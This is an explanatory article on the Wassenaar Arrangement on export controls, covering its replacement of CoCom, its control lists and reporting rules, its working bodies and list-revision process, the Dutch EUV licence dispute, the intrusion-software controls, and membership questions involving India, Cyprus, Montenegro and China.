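# The Wassenaar Arrangement: its bodies, decision rules and membership

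## Why the Arrangement replaced CoCom, and what its members agreed in 1996

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 states on the export of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. It is named after the suburb of The Hague where negotiators agreed in 1995 to set it up. Its members (officially "Participating States") include the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India, Japan and most of Europe, but not China. They maintain two common lists of items, and each member controls the export of those items through its own laws. Members also tell one another about some of their sales and export refusals. Any member can block a change to the lists or the entry of a new state, but it cannot block another member's exports.

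An export control is a rule of national law that bars companies from sending certain goods abroad without a government licence. Before granting one, officials usually want to know who the buyer is and how the buyer intends to use the goods. The reasons for licensing weapons are obvious, but dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, are harder to handle. Carbon-fibre composites, for example, are used in both missile structures and sports equipment. Banning their export outright would damage a good deal of ordinary trade, but leaving them uncontrolled might help a foreign missile programme. Licensing lets officials decide case by case. However, a buyer refused by one government can try another, so supplier states have an interest in coordinating.

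### The end of CoCom

During the Cold War, Western states coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive items on CoCom's lists to a target country first had to ask the committee, and any other member could block the sale by objecting.

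By the early 1990s CoCom had lost its main target. According to the official history that the Wassenaar Arrangement's members approved in 1998, included in its *Basic Documents* (2015), CoCom's East-West focus no longer suited the risks they faced. On 16 November 1993, in The Hague, representatives of the 17 CoCom states agreed to wind the committee up and build a successor, provisionally called the "New Forum". They confirmed the decision in Wassenaar on 29 and 30 March 1994, and CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March. Controls continued in the meantime, at least on paper, because the states agreed to keep using the CoCom lists in national law until they had new ones. Six countries that had cooperated with CoCom without belonging to it (Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland) then joined the talks.

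The former adversaries Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia joined the negotiations in September 1995. On 19 December, the 28 states announced at the Peace Palace in The Hague that they would establish the Arrangement, with a secretariat in Vienna. The first Plenary, the meeting of all members that takes the Arrangement's decisions, opened in April 1996 with Argentina, South Korea and Romania as additional founders. The delegations could not agree on every point and suspended the meeting for three months. When they resumed on 11 and 12 July, Bulgaria and Ukraine had also joined, and the 33 founders adopted the Initial Elements, the document that sets out the Arrangement's purposes, procedures and entry criteria. The new lists and the exchange of information took effect on 1 November 1996.

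Eight of those 33 founders had been under CoCom's embargo. A CoCom-style veto probably could not have survived their arrival, because a veto over exports is workable only while members agree on which countries to keep the goods from, and with Russia as a member there was no such agreement. The founders declared that the Arrangement would not target any state or group of states and would not impede genuine civil trade.

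The members set out to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms, meaning roughly build-ups that threaten the peace of a region. The Initial Elements contain no test for recognising one. In 1998 the members adopted a list of questions to help, including whether the quantities exceed what the buyer is likely to need and whether the buyer has territorial disputes with its neighbours. The list is non-binding and does not rank the questions, so two governments can apply it to the same buyer and reach opposite conclusions.

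### National discretion

National discretion replaced CoCom's veto. Under section II of the Initial Elements, the decision to approve or refuse any transfer is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". If one member refuses a sale, the others need not refuse a similar one. Each member must control the listed items, which in practice means requiring a licence for them, but it remains free to grant the licences its exporters request. Members have also recorded a commitment to "maximum restraint" where they judge the risks greatest, especially in regions at war, but they made this a matter of national policy, so each judges its own conduct.

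The members make joint decisions by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no member objects. This rule does not apply to export licences, which each member decides on its own.

The Initial Elements are a political understanding, not a treaty, although journalists sometimes call the Arrangement one. They contain no penalties and no procedure for settling disputes, and members carry them out through "national legislation and policies". An exporter who ships a listed item from the Netherlands without a licence, for example, breaks Dutch law and answers to a Dutch court. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, the Plenary agreed the current lists in December 2025, but the date they take effect can differ between members.

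### The two lists and the two annexes

The Munitions List has 22 main entries for military items, from rifles and ammunition to tanks, warships and the technology for making them. The much longer List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies has nine categories, from special materials through electronics, computers and telecommunications to aerospace. Within each category, the entries fall under five letters: A for equipment and components, B for the machines that test or produce them, C for materials, D for software and E for technology (know-how). Members exempt knowledge "in the public domain" and basic scientific research from these controls.

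Most dual-use entries turn on a measurable threshold, and an entry that matters later in this section shows how that works. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), entry 3.B.1.f covers lithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. A scanner falls under control if its light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. It also falls under control if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less, by this formula:

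smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine meets the first condition because the list defines EUV light as having wavelengths between 5 and 124 nanometres. An older machine with a 193-nanometre source and an aperture of 1.35 meets neither condition, because its wavelength is not shorter than 193 nanometres and the formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. A member that wants to control the older machine must do so on its own authority.

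The dual-use list has two annexes, the Sensitive List and, within it, the Very Sensitive List. The annexes mainly add stricter reporting for items already on the main list. Members have also promised "extreme vigilance" over Very Sensitive items, subject to their own national conditions. A US government guide for exporters, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, describes the items in the sensitive annex as "militarily critical". In the 2022 text, the electronics section of the Sensitive List covers only certain powerful microwave amplifiers and transistors, space-qualified atomic clocks, and some related software and know-how, but no lithography machines. The main list's information security section, which covers encryption, has no entries on the Sensitive List.

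Russia and Ukraine attached a reservation to this system. In a footnote to the Initial Elements, they describe "this list" as a reference list, meant to help select dual-use goods that could contribute to a country's own production of conventional munitions. It is unclear which list they mean. The wording suggests the dual-use list, but the footnote mark follows the words "Munitions List", and the same note appears at the foot of the first page of entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022), so formally it belongs to that list. France shared the reservation until 2009, when the Plenary removed its name at French request. Nothing else in the Initial Elements excuses Russia or Ukraine from controlling the listed items, although "reference list" sounds weaker than a list of items that a state undertakes to control.

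### What members report to one another

Members cannot stop each other's sales, so they depend on exchanging information for much of the control that the veto gave them in CoCom. As part of the general exchange, members share what they know about risky buyers outside the Arrangement: the companies and routes a state uses to acquire technology, its weapons projects and the components they still lack, and the quality of its own export controls. Since 2003 they have also circulated "Regional Views" on parts of the world that worry them. The Initial Elements describe the exchange as voluntary and offer only an indicative list of topics.

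The specific exchange has firmer rules, and all of them concern sales to non-members.

| Event | Items | Form of the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member delivers arms | Eight categories of weapon | Quantity and recipient state, with model and type except for missiles | Every six months |
| A member refuses a licence | Whole dual-use list | Aggregate | Twice a year |
| A member refuses a licence | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Individual | Preferably 30 days after the refusal, at most 60 |
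| A member grants a licence or makes a transfer | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Aggregate | Twice a year |
| A member grants a licence for an essentially identical sale that another member refused in the past three years | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Individual, to all members | Preferably 30 days after the approval, at most 60 |

The eight arms categories are battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large artillery, military aircraft and drones, military helicopters, warships, missiles, and small arms and light weapons. The founders took the first seven from the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, and the Plenary added small arms in 2003. It also tightened some definitions, such as by lowering the general size threshold for warships from 750 tonnes to 150 in 2002. The categories are still much narrower than the Munitions List. For example, ammunition needs a licence,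 but members need not report deliveries of it. The arms reporting rules cover only deliveries, so a government that turns down a tank sale is not specifically required to tell the others.

For dual-use goods, the detail members report about a refused licence depends heavily on which list the item is on. A half-yearly aggregate report gives the destination country, the item, the number of licences and the reason for refusal. An individual denial notification for a Sensitive List item also gives the names and addresses of the intended recipient, any intermediaries and the end user, along with the buyer's stated use for the item. A licensing officer in another country can act on these details if the same buyer tries there, whereas the aggregate report is of little help.

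The wording also leaves a loophole. Members report refusals that are "relevant to the purposes of the Arrangement", and each member decides whether its own refusals are relevant.

The day counts and the three-year window come from the Initial Elements as amended to July 2014. The Wassenaar Arrangement's current *About Us* page still gives six-monthly reports and eight arms categories, and refers readers to the same sections of the Initial Elements for details. It gives no figures for the faster deadlines, which it calls "shorter reporting time-frames".

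All information that members exchange is confidential and has the status of privileged diplomatic communications. Any use they make of it is also confidential. In a statement about 2025, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Plenary chair reported that members had continued to exchange information on transfers and on arms flows to regions of concern. Outsiders learn little more than this, and they cannot count the denials or find out how often one member has sold what another refused.

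### An invented case

Suppose that on 3 March 2024 State A refuses a company's application to sell space-qualified atomic clocks, a Sensitive List item, to a satellite firm in a country outside the Arrangement. State A should notify the other members by 2 April, and must do so by 2 May. Its notification identifies the clocks, the satellite firm and the reason for the refusal.

The firm then goes to a supplier in State B, which applies to its own government for a licence to sell essentially identical clocks. State B's officials have the notification on file. They may ask State A the reasons for its refusal, but the Initial Elements do not require them to. On 10 March 2026 they approve the sale. Only two years have passed since the refusal, so State B must now send all the other members an undercut notification, which reports that it has licensed what another member refused. It should send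 this by 9 April and must send it by 9 May. State B does not have to hold the shipment until it has sent the notification, so the clocks may well arrive first.

State A can complain in Vienna or through its ambassador, which may embarrass State B, but the rules impose no other penalty. Small changes to the facts would remove even that embarrassment. If State B had waited until April 2027, the three years would have run out, and the licence would have appeared only in a half-yearly total. State B would never have owed an undercut notification if the clocks had been on the main dual-use list but in neither annex. The founders also left "essentially identical" undefined, which gives a government some room to argue that its sale was a different one.

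### The Dutch licence for an EUV machine

A Dutch export licence shows how members' discretion works when a powerful member objects. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which chipmakers need for the most advanced processors. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed it to sell one to a Chinese customer, widely reported to be the chipmaker SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, from January 2020, gives the fullest contemporary account of what followed, relying largely on unnamed officials.

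According to those officials, Washington first looked for a way to block the sale under US law. US rules at the time covered many advanced goods made abroad by foreign companies and sold to China, but only if American components made up more than a quarter of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and, according to one source, found that it fell short of that share. Washington therefore had to try to persuade the Dutch government instead. American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks, and US defence officials explained the security risks to their Dutch counterparts. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale during a visit in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, a US official raised the matter again, and the Americans gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the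 technology.

ASML's licence had by then expired unused, on 30 June 2019. The Dutch foreign ministry's public database showed no new licence in the following eight weeks, the normal period for considering a renewal, and the $150 million machine stayed where it was. Reuters concluded that the pressure appeared to have worked. In the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to US pressure*, ASML's spokeswoman called that an incorrect reading of events and said the government was still processing the renewal. DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) reports that the ambassador confirmed the pressure on the record. China's ambassador was meanwhile urging the Dutch not to give in. The timing makes it likelier that American lobbying decided the outcome, but this is hard to establish because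 the foreign ministry would not discuss individual cases and said only that the government has "sovereign discretion" over dual-use licences.

The Arrangement played a small part in this. EUV machines were on the common list, so the Netherlands required a licence for them, which it could withhold. As van Gerven pointed out in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*, Washington had no formal means of forcing ASML to stop selling the machines to China, though it could appeal to the Arrangement. Under CoCom, a single American objection would have blocked the sales. The reporting rules hardly applied either. Leaving an application pending is not refusing it, so the Dutch arguably had nothing to notify. Even an outright refusal would probably have appeared only in a half-yearly total, because lithography machines seem not to have been on the Sensitive List at the time.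 They are absent from the 2022 list, which marks many deleted entries with the year of their removal but shows no such entry for them.

The argument over who decides continued after the original licence ended. In June 2026, ASML denied a US suggestion that one of its EUV machines had reached China in breach of export controls (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). That November, the US Congress was considering a bill that could end ASML's business in China. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

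## The Plenary, the working bodies and the yearly review of the control lists

Several other bodies prepare the Plenary's decisions or keep business moving between its meetings.

| Body | What it does | When it meets | Chair in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary | Takes all formal decisions | Usually two days in December | South Korea |
| General Working Group | Prepares policy decisions and guidelines | A few days in May and October | Belgium |
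| Experts Group | Negotiates changes to the lists | Two formal sessions and one informal session a year | Netherlands |
| Licensing and Enforcement Officers Meeting | Compares how members apply the controls | Once a year | Canada |
| Vienna Points of Contact | Handle administration and pass on information | Every month or two | South Korea |

The information on the chairs comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Most of the meeting times come from Evans's *Revising export control lists* (2014), a detailed study that quotes delegates on how the bodies work. Some of the practices it describes may have changed since then.

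### What each body does

A different member chairs the Plenary each year. The meeting lasts about two days and makes all its decisions by consensus. It adopts the annual budget, approves guidelines, admits new members and changes the control lists. According to Evans, most of the people attending took no part in the year's working meetings and know the proposals only from briefings. A government that cannot accept a list change at the Plenary has to give the others a political explanation, so the experts try to settle such objections before the December Plenary.

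The General Working Group deals with policy. It drafts guidelines on how to apply the control lists but does not change the lists themselves. In 2001 it produced a one-paragraph statement that transfers of controlled technology carry a risk whatever the medium, and by 2006 it had developed this into two pages of advice. In a *General Debate Statement* (2026), György Molnár, who heads the secretariat, put the number of such documents at 25. They are not binding, and the guidelines on licensing dual-use goods state that "best practices" are not necessarily common practices, because some members do not follow all of them.

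Most of the bargaining over the lists takes place in the Experts Group. Its chair needs diplomatic skill and a good command of technical English, and some countries decline their turn as chair. Members informally ask each chair to stay for two years, because a new chair spends most of the first year learning the job. The Netherlands became chair in January 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), and is now in its second year.

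Some members put far more work into the group than others. When Evans wrote, Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely sent anyone, Canada and Sweden usually sent one or two people, and the United States, Britain and Russia typically sent ten or more. Companies cannot attend independently, but a government may include an industry specialist in its delegation, usually just for the discussion of one technology. The specialist must represent the government's interests. The European Union also attends as part of a national delegation, normally that of the country holding the EU presidency.

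The Licensing and Enforcement Officers Meeting brings together licensing officers, who decide whether a product matches an entry on the control lists, and customs officers, who make a similar judgement at the border. They compare cases and advise the General Working Group. Members choose the chair each year for expertise rather than by rotation, and Canada has held the post since before 2025.

The Vienna Points of Contact are mostly diplomats at members' embassies and missions in the city. They handle matters such as the budget and the building, and they get instructions from their capitals when a negotiation takes an unexpected turn. Many also cover other Vienna organisations, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. For some smaller countries, this diplomat may be the only person who ever attends a Wassenaar meeting.

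The secretariat supports all these meetings. Molnár, a Hungarian ambassador, has three senior officers. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Vacancy Notice No. 1/2026* (2026) describes the job of the one responsible for the control lists, who writes the Experts Group's reports, drafts decisions, follows new technology and protects confidential information. Candidates must come from a member state and obtain a national security clearance. The salary starts at about $158,000, including a cost-of-living adjustment. The Arrangement calls its secretariat "small", but its yearly public statements give neither a headcount nor a total budget. The staff can tell delegates what earlier negotiators changed and why, which matters when governments keep replacing their experts. The staff have no vote on the lists and no say over licences.

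### The test for a dual-use item

Members agreed their criteria for the dual-use list in 1994, while they were still negotiating CoCom's successor, and amended them in 2004 and 2005. In the text that the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) publishes, an item should be a "major or key" element in a country's own ability to develop, produce, use or improve military equipment. Members should also consider:

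- whether suppliers outside the Arrangement can provide it
- whether governments can control its export effectively
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively
- whether another export control regime already covers it.

The criteria do not specify how much weight each point should carry. If non-members sell an item freely, controlling it may do little more than send customers to those suppliers, but the criteria do not forbid members from listing it. Only the point about other regimes includes a presumption, which is against listing an item that one of them controls.

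The two annexes have stricter tests. An item on the Sensitive List should relate directly to advanced conventional military capabilities and be one whose spread could significantly undermine the Arrangement's aims. Members should leave out general commercial materials and components. An item on the Very Sensitive List should be essential to the most advanced capabilities.

An entry can meet one criterion while failing another, as happened with computers. To specify a powerful computer, CoCom eventually invented a measure called "composite theoretical performance", counted in millions of theoretical operations per second, which the Arrangement inherited. The measure gave officials a clear threshold, but no manufacturer used it, so companies had to carry out extra tests to find out whether they needed a licence. In the 1990s, Evans writes, a change took around two years to get from proposal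 to national law, and a computer's performance was likely to double in that time. The experts therefore had to guess how high to set the threshold. Later, buyers could connect many ordinary machines into a powerful one, which made the hardware almost impossible to control however precisely the list described it. Members kept a limited control on large single purchases and turned their attention to the software that links the machines.

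### From a national proposal to the Plenary

Almost anyone can suggest a change to the control lists, but only a government can submit a proposal, so a company first has to persuade its own officials. Companies often ask for removals, especially when foreign competitors can sell the same product without a licence. Ideas also come from within government. A defence ministry may notice a weapon component that the lists miss, or a licensing officer may find that exporters keep misreading an entry. In the United States, the Commerce Department holds regular technical advisory meetings where industry, academics and campaign groups can suggest changes.

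The proposing government fills in a form with 13 sections, including the current and proposed wording, the technical justification, the item's availability abroad and a date for reviewing the new text. A 2007 proposal on fibre lasers illustrates the kind of argument officials expect. According to the proposal, the lasers were light, small and efficient enough to run on batteries, so someone could build them into a portable weapon for dazzling people. The danger to the naked eye could extend for hundreds of metres or even kilometres.

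Governments usually upload their proposals to a secure system in early March. The secretariat then compiles the history of each entry, including the reasons for earlier changes, while the other members work out their positions. Evans counts roughly 60 proposals in an average year, a modest number for a dual-use list of more than 1,000 items, though one proposal can affect several entries.

Evans is inconsistent about when the Experts Group first meets each year. In one passage, the group holds formal sessions in March or April and in September, with an informal session in June or July. In another, its first meeting is in June. The spring date seems more likely because both passages describe informal talks over the summer. Each session usually lasts two weeks, which fits Evans's figure of about six weeks of discussion a year.

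At the first session, the experts sort related proposals into groups and set up technical working groups for the harder ones. Other members may offer counter-proposals. The session ends with a poll of each state's position on each proposal. Over the summer, delegates try to find wording and thresholds that everyone can accept, partly in private talks between governments and partly in informal meetings that the secretariat does not run.

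In the autumn, the experts send the Plenary the texts they have agreed on. They drop the rest or carry them over to the next year. By an unwritten rule, a proposal can stay under discussion for only three years, after which its sponsor has to withdraw and rework it. A single determined opponent can therefore defeat a proposal without raising it at the Plenary.

### From the Plenary into law

After the Plenary, the Arrangement publishes the new lists on its website with a summary of the changes. The changes affect exporters only once they are part of national law, which happens automatically in some countries. Others have to translate the text or fit it into a different list, which can take almost a year. Some countries mark where each entry came from. In its consolidated control list, for example, the UK government (2025) puts a W beside Wassenaar entries, WS beside those from the Sensitive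 List and WVS beside those from the Very Sensitive List.

The European Commission updates the EU's common dual-use list by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. The Commission reports doing this seven times between September 2021 and December 2025 to keep the list in line with the international regimes and with further controls that EU countries had accepted.

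The EU's latest update took almost a year. The Plenary ended on 4 December 2025, and the Commission announced its revised list on 14 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. According to AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a company that sells export compliance software, the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 19 November and entered into force the next day, about two weeks before the next Plenary was due. The previous update followed much the same timetable. The Commission adopted the 2024 changes on 8 September 2025 and they were published on 14 November, according to ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

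These dates allow an estimate of how long a new entry takes. If a member had submitted a proposal in March 2025 and nobody had objected, the Plenary could have adopted it that December, and exporters in the EU would have needed a licence from 20 November 2026, about 20 months after the proposal. If the same entry had needed three rounds of negotiation, the member would have had to submit it in March 2023, 44 months before it reached EU law. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years. This fits the 33 months that a proposal needing three rounds would take to reach the Plenary, but it leaves out the further wait for national or EU law.

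### Routine work: the December 2025 Plenary

The changes that members agreed in December 2025 mostly adjusted existing entries. Members updated or clarified the controls on lasers, including types that carmakers, shipbuilders and aerospace companies often use, and on imaging sensors and cameras. They also revised entries for seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites.

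Members also removed the entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems, which they now consider to have no military significance. They explained that the items no longer pass the basic test for the dual-use list. They did not argue that non-members could supply the same equipment, although this may have come up in the confidential discussions.

The chair's summary for 2025 lists no wholly new controls. In 2024, members added sub-orbital spacecraft to the Munitions List. They also expanded the dual-use list to cover technology for making certain metal alloy powders, which manufacturers use in high-performance 3D printing. Neither summary gives the number of proposals that failed.

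Members have loosened controls before. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Public Statement 2012 Plenary Meeting* (2012), they reported relaxing controls on gas turbine engines and machine tools while tightening them on spacecraft and some mobile telecommunications equipment. That Plenary also ordered a systematic review of the lists, and members reported in 2025 that a systematic review was continuing.

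### Correcting a mistake: intrusion software

In December 2013, the Plenary added controls connected with "intrusion software". By then, researchers had found European-made spyware in use against dissidents in Bahrain and elsewhere. Members defined intrusion software as software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that either extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They controlled systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, because that could have meant that the owner of an infected laptop needed a licence to take it abroad.

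The technology control worried security researchers most. To report a flaw in a program, a researcher may have to show the program's maker exactly how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation can count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the maker is in another country, sending the report might need an export licence. The exemption for information in the public domain does not cover these reports, because researchers send them privately to give the maker time to fix the flaw before criminals find out about it. Companies hired to test their clients' defences by attacking them had similar concerns about their tools.

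Members put the decision into national law at very different speeds. The EU brought the new controls into force at the end of 2014. On 20 May 2015, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for products that could exploit previously unknown flaws. The department received more than 250 comments, many from security companies and researchers who feared that the rule would slow the repair of dangerous flaws. It did not put the rule into force.

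American officials could rewrite their own rule, but part of the problem lay in the Wassenaar text that the United States had agreed to in 2013, and changing that text required a new consensus. The December 2016 Plenary did not accept the main changes the United States wanted. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher and prominent critic of the controls, joined the US delegation for the negotiations, and in December 2017 the Plenary narrowed the text. The phrase "command and control" replaced the broader references to operating and communicating with intrusion software. New notes exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, as well as software that only delivers updates and does so with the owner's permission.

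The United States did not apply these controls throughout the dispute. It brought the narrower version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the Plenary agreed to the original.

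## How membership grew to 42, with India admitted and China outside

Nine states have joined the Arrangement since its 33 founders set it up in 1996. Under the Initial Elements, it is open "on a global and non-discriminatory basis" to states that comply with the criteria in Appendix 4, but admission also requires the consensus of existing members.

### The entry criteria

When members assess an applicant, they consider:

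- whether it produces or exports arms or industrial equipment
- whether it uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference for its own export controls, a point that the Plenary added in 2003
- its policies against the spread of weapons
- whether its export controls are fully effective.

The third point covers commitment to the guidelines and lists of the other export control regimes, which are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group (for chemical and biological materials). It also covers commitment to the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

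Under Appendix 4, members take the factors on this list, among others, "into consideration" as an index of what an applicant could contribute. They can therefore admit a state that falls short on one of them, and a state that does well on all of them has no right to join. According to the stricter wording of the summary that members approved in 1998, an applicant "must" produce or export relevant goods, have suitable policies and maintain fully effective controls.

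The Wassenaar Arrangement also publishes guidelines on what an application should include. They suggest that a government describe the controlled goods its industry makes, how many export licences it has issued in recent years and where the goods went. It should also explain how its officials check that a buyer will not divert the goods, and what penalties exporters face for breaking the rules. Members then judge the application "at their discretion".

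Existing members have reason to be careful about admitting new ones. The Arrangement has no observer status in which a newcomer could first prove itself, and no procedure for expelling a member. Once admitted, a state can block list changes and other applicants for as long as it stays.

### Who joined, and who is still waiting

| State | Date |
|---|---|
| Slovenia | Welcomed as a member at the Plenary of 8–9 December 2004 |
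| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Malta | Admitted between April and June 2005 |
| Croatia | Admitted on 29 June 2005 |
| South Africa | Admitted in December 2005, formal entry on 28 February 2006 |
| Mexico | Formal entry on 25 January 2012 |
| India | Admitted at the Plenary of 6–7 December 2017, formal entry on 8 December |

No state joined in the first eight years. In December 2003 the Plenary agreed to study the pending applications case by case, and over the next two years members admitted seven states. According to *The Republic of Croatia admitted to the Wassenaar Arrangement (WA) full membership* (2005), from Croatia's foreign ministry, members approved Croatia at a special meeting in June rather than waiting for a Plenary, with an exchange of diplomatic notes to follow the next day.

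South Africa's application also went quickly. The cabinet approved the idea of joining on 1 December 2004, and the Plenary admitted the country about a year later, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement* by the South African foreign ministry (DIRCO). By then, South Africa had already written the 2003 Wassenaar lists into its law on arms exports.

Five of the seven new members had joined the European Union in May 2004. Cyprus joined the EU on the same day but is now the only EU country outside the Arrangement. Its export policies are probably not the reason, because by the mid-2000s it belonged to two other export control regimes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, according to the Norwegian government's table *Oversikt over medlemsskap i de multilaterale eksportkontrollregimene*.

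A Turkish veto is the most obvious explanation for Cyprus's absence, since Turkey is a founding member and does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus. *EU attaches particular importance to Cyprus problem for Turkey relations* (Cyprus Mail, 2024) reports that in October 2024 the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, said Turkey was still vetoing Cypriot applications to various international organisations, including the OECD. Cyprus's Press and Information Office (2024) describes the same EU complaint in general terms. Neither account mentions the Wassenaar Arrangement or shows that Cyprus applied to it, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

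For dual-use goods, being outside the Arrangement makes little difference to Cypriot exporters, because the EU's control list applies to them and incorporates the Wassenaar entries. However, the Cypriot government has no vote on those entries and does not receive the members' confidential reports. If Japan refuses a licence to export a listed item to a Cypriot company, it should also report the refusal, as it would for a company in any other country outside the Arrangement.

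The evidence of a veto is stronger for Montenegro, which began trying to join about ten years ago. Its government says it has met all the formal conditions and that Russia "has been obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time". The Russian embassy did not answer questions from the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe, whose report appears in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The European Commission has said that one member, which it did not name, blocked the last step of Albania's accession. A military analyst quoted in the Radio Free Europe report says Serbia is also waiting.

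Montenegro's laws already refer to both Wassenaar lists, so its application has probably failed because Russia is hostile to it for joining NATO, and better export controls would not help.

### India's accession

India long distrusted the export control regimes. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in June 2026 that India and Mexico were both sceptical at first because they thought the regimes kept advanced technology from them. India had particular reason to think so, as supplier states had restricted sales to it for testing nuclear weapons and staying outside the NPT.

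India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016. In April 2017, it revised its national control list, known as SCOMET, to include the items on the Wassenaar lists. This addressed the criterion that members had added in 2003, so Indian exporters were working with the common entries before the Plenary made its decision.

Indian Defence Review lists Russia, the United States and France among the supporters of India's application. France held the Plenary chair in 2017 and served with Japan as co-rapporteur, according to the government statement in the Embassy of India in Tokyo's *India Joins the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017). In the statement, the Indian government credits the two countries with guidance during the preparations and thanks all 41 members for their support.

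The Plenary of 6–7 December 2017 agreed to admit India once it had completed the formalities. India joined on 8 December, when its ambassador in Vienna, Renu Pall, completed an exchange of letters with the French chair, Jean-Louis Falconi, as recorded in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *India becomes 42nd WA Participating State, 8 Dec. 2017* (2017). Indian Defence Review instead dates India's entry to 7 December, the date of the Plenary's decision.

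India still had not signed the NPT, and adherence to the treaty is one of the factors in Appendix 4. When members announced India's admission, they confirmed that the existing criteria still applied. Because these are only factors to weigh, members could weigh India's position on the NPT against its industry, its new control list and its membership of the missile regime. They have not published their reasoning, but India's admission shows that a state can join without signing the treaty.

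According to Udayavani, an Indian newspaper, Indian officials also expected Wassenaar membership to strengthen India's case for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China had been blocking its application. China could not block India's entry to the Wassenaar Arrangement because it was not a member.

### What membership gave India

Reports at the time focused on trade. WorldECR's *Wassenaar Arrangement admits India as a member* (2017) says membership was expected to make high-technology partnerships with Indian industry easier, and PTC News' *India joins the Wassenaar Arrangement* links these partnerships to India's defence and space programmes.

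Membership did not entitle India to arms or dual-use goods from other members. A fact sheet DIRCO published when South Africa joined explains that members have no obligation to supply one another and should be as careful in trading with each other as they are with outsiders. A good record of meeting the commitments would, however, count in a member's favour when another government considers a licence application. Any commercial benefit to India therefore depends on how much other governments trust its export controls, and is hard to separate from the effect of its closer relations with the United States and France.

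India's admission had a more definite effect on reporting. The reporting rules cover only sales to non-members, so the other 41 members no longer had to tell one another about sensitive exports to India, or send an undercut notification when they licensed a sale there that another member had refused. In return, India had to report its own exports to non-members.

India also gained a say in the Arrangement's decisions, including those on new members, which could matter if China or Pakistan applied. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) welcomed India's contributions in its first year as a member. Six years after joining, India chaired the Plenary, and Ambassador Jaideep Mazumdar presided over the meeting in Vienna on 30 November 2023 (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes*, 2023).

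### Did China apply?

China, the world's largest exporter of goods and a major arms supplier, is not a member. Sources disagree about whether it ever tried to join. According to SIPRI, China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 2000s and applied to the other three regimes, including the Wassenaar Arrangement. The applications stalled because members were still worried about China's record on proliferation, and China then lost interest. SIPRI describes all three as still pending.

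A diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied for membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement". The newspaper's February 2026 article, republished as The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, states as fact that China has yet to apply. It confirms that China applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004 and that members did not accept the application. It also cites a 2015 report by Saferworld, a non-governmental organisation, which found a sense among Chinese policy elites that China was unlikely to apply to Wassenaar until the missile regime admitted it. This finding suggests that China did not already have a decade-old application to Wassenaar pending.

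The official record does not establish whether China applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement. China's foreign ministry describes five rounds of dialogue with the Arrangement on control principles and best practices, the last in 2008, but these talks neither prove nor rule out an application. In 2005 the Arrangement reported "outreach" to South Africa and China in the same sentence, and South Africa was seeking membership at the time. The Plenary's yearly statements often mention current applications but do not name the applicants.

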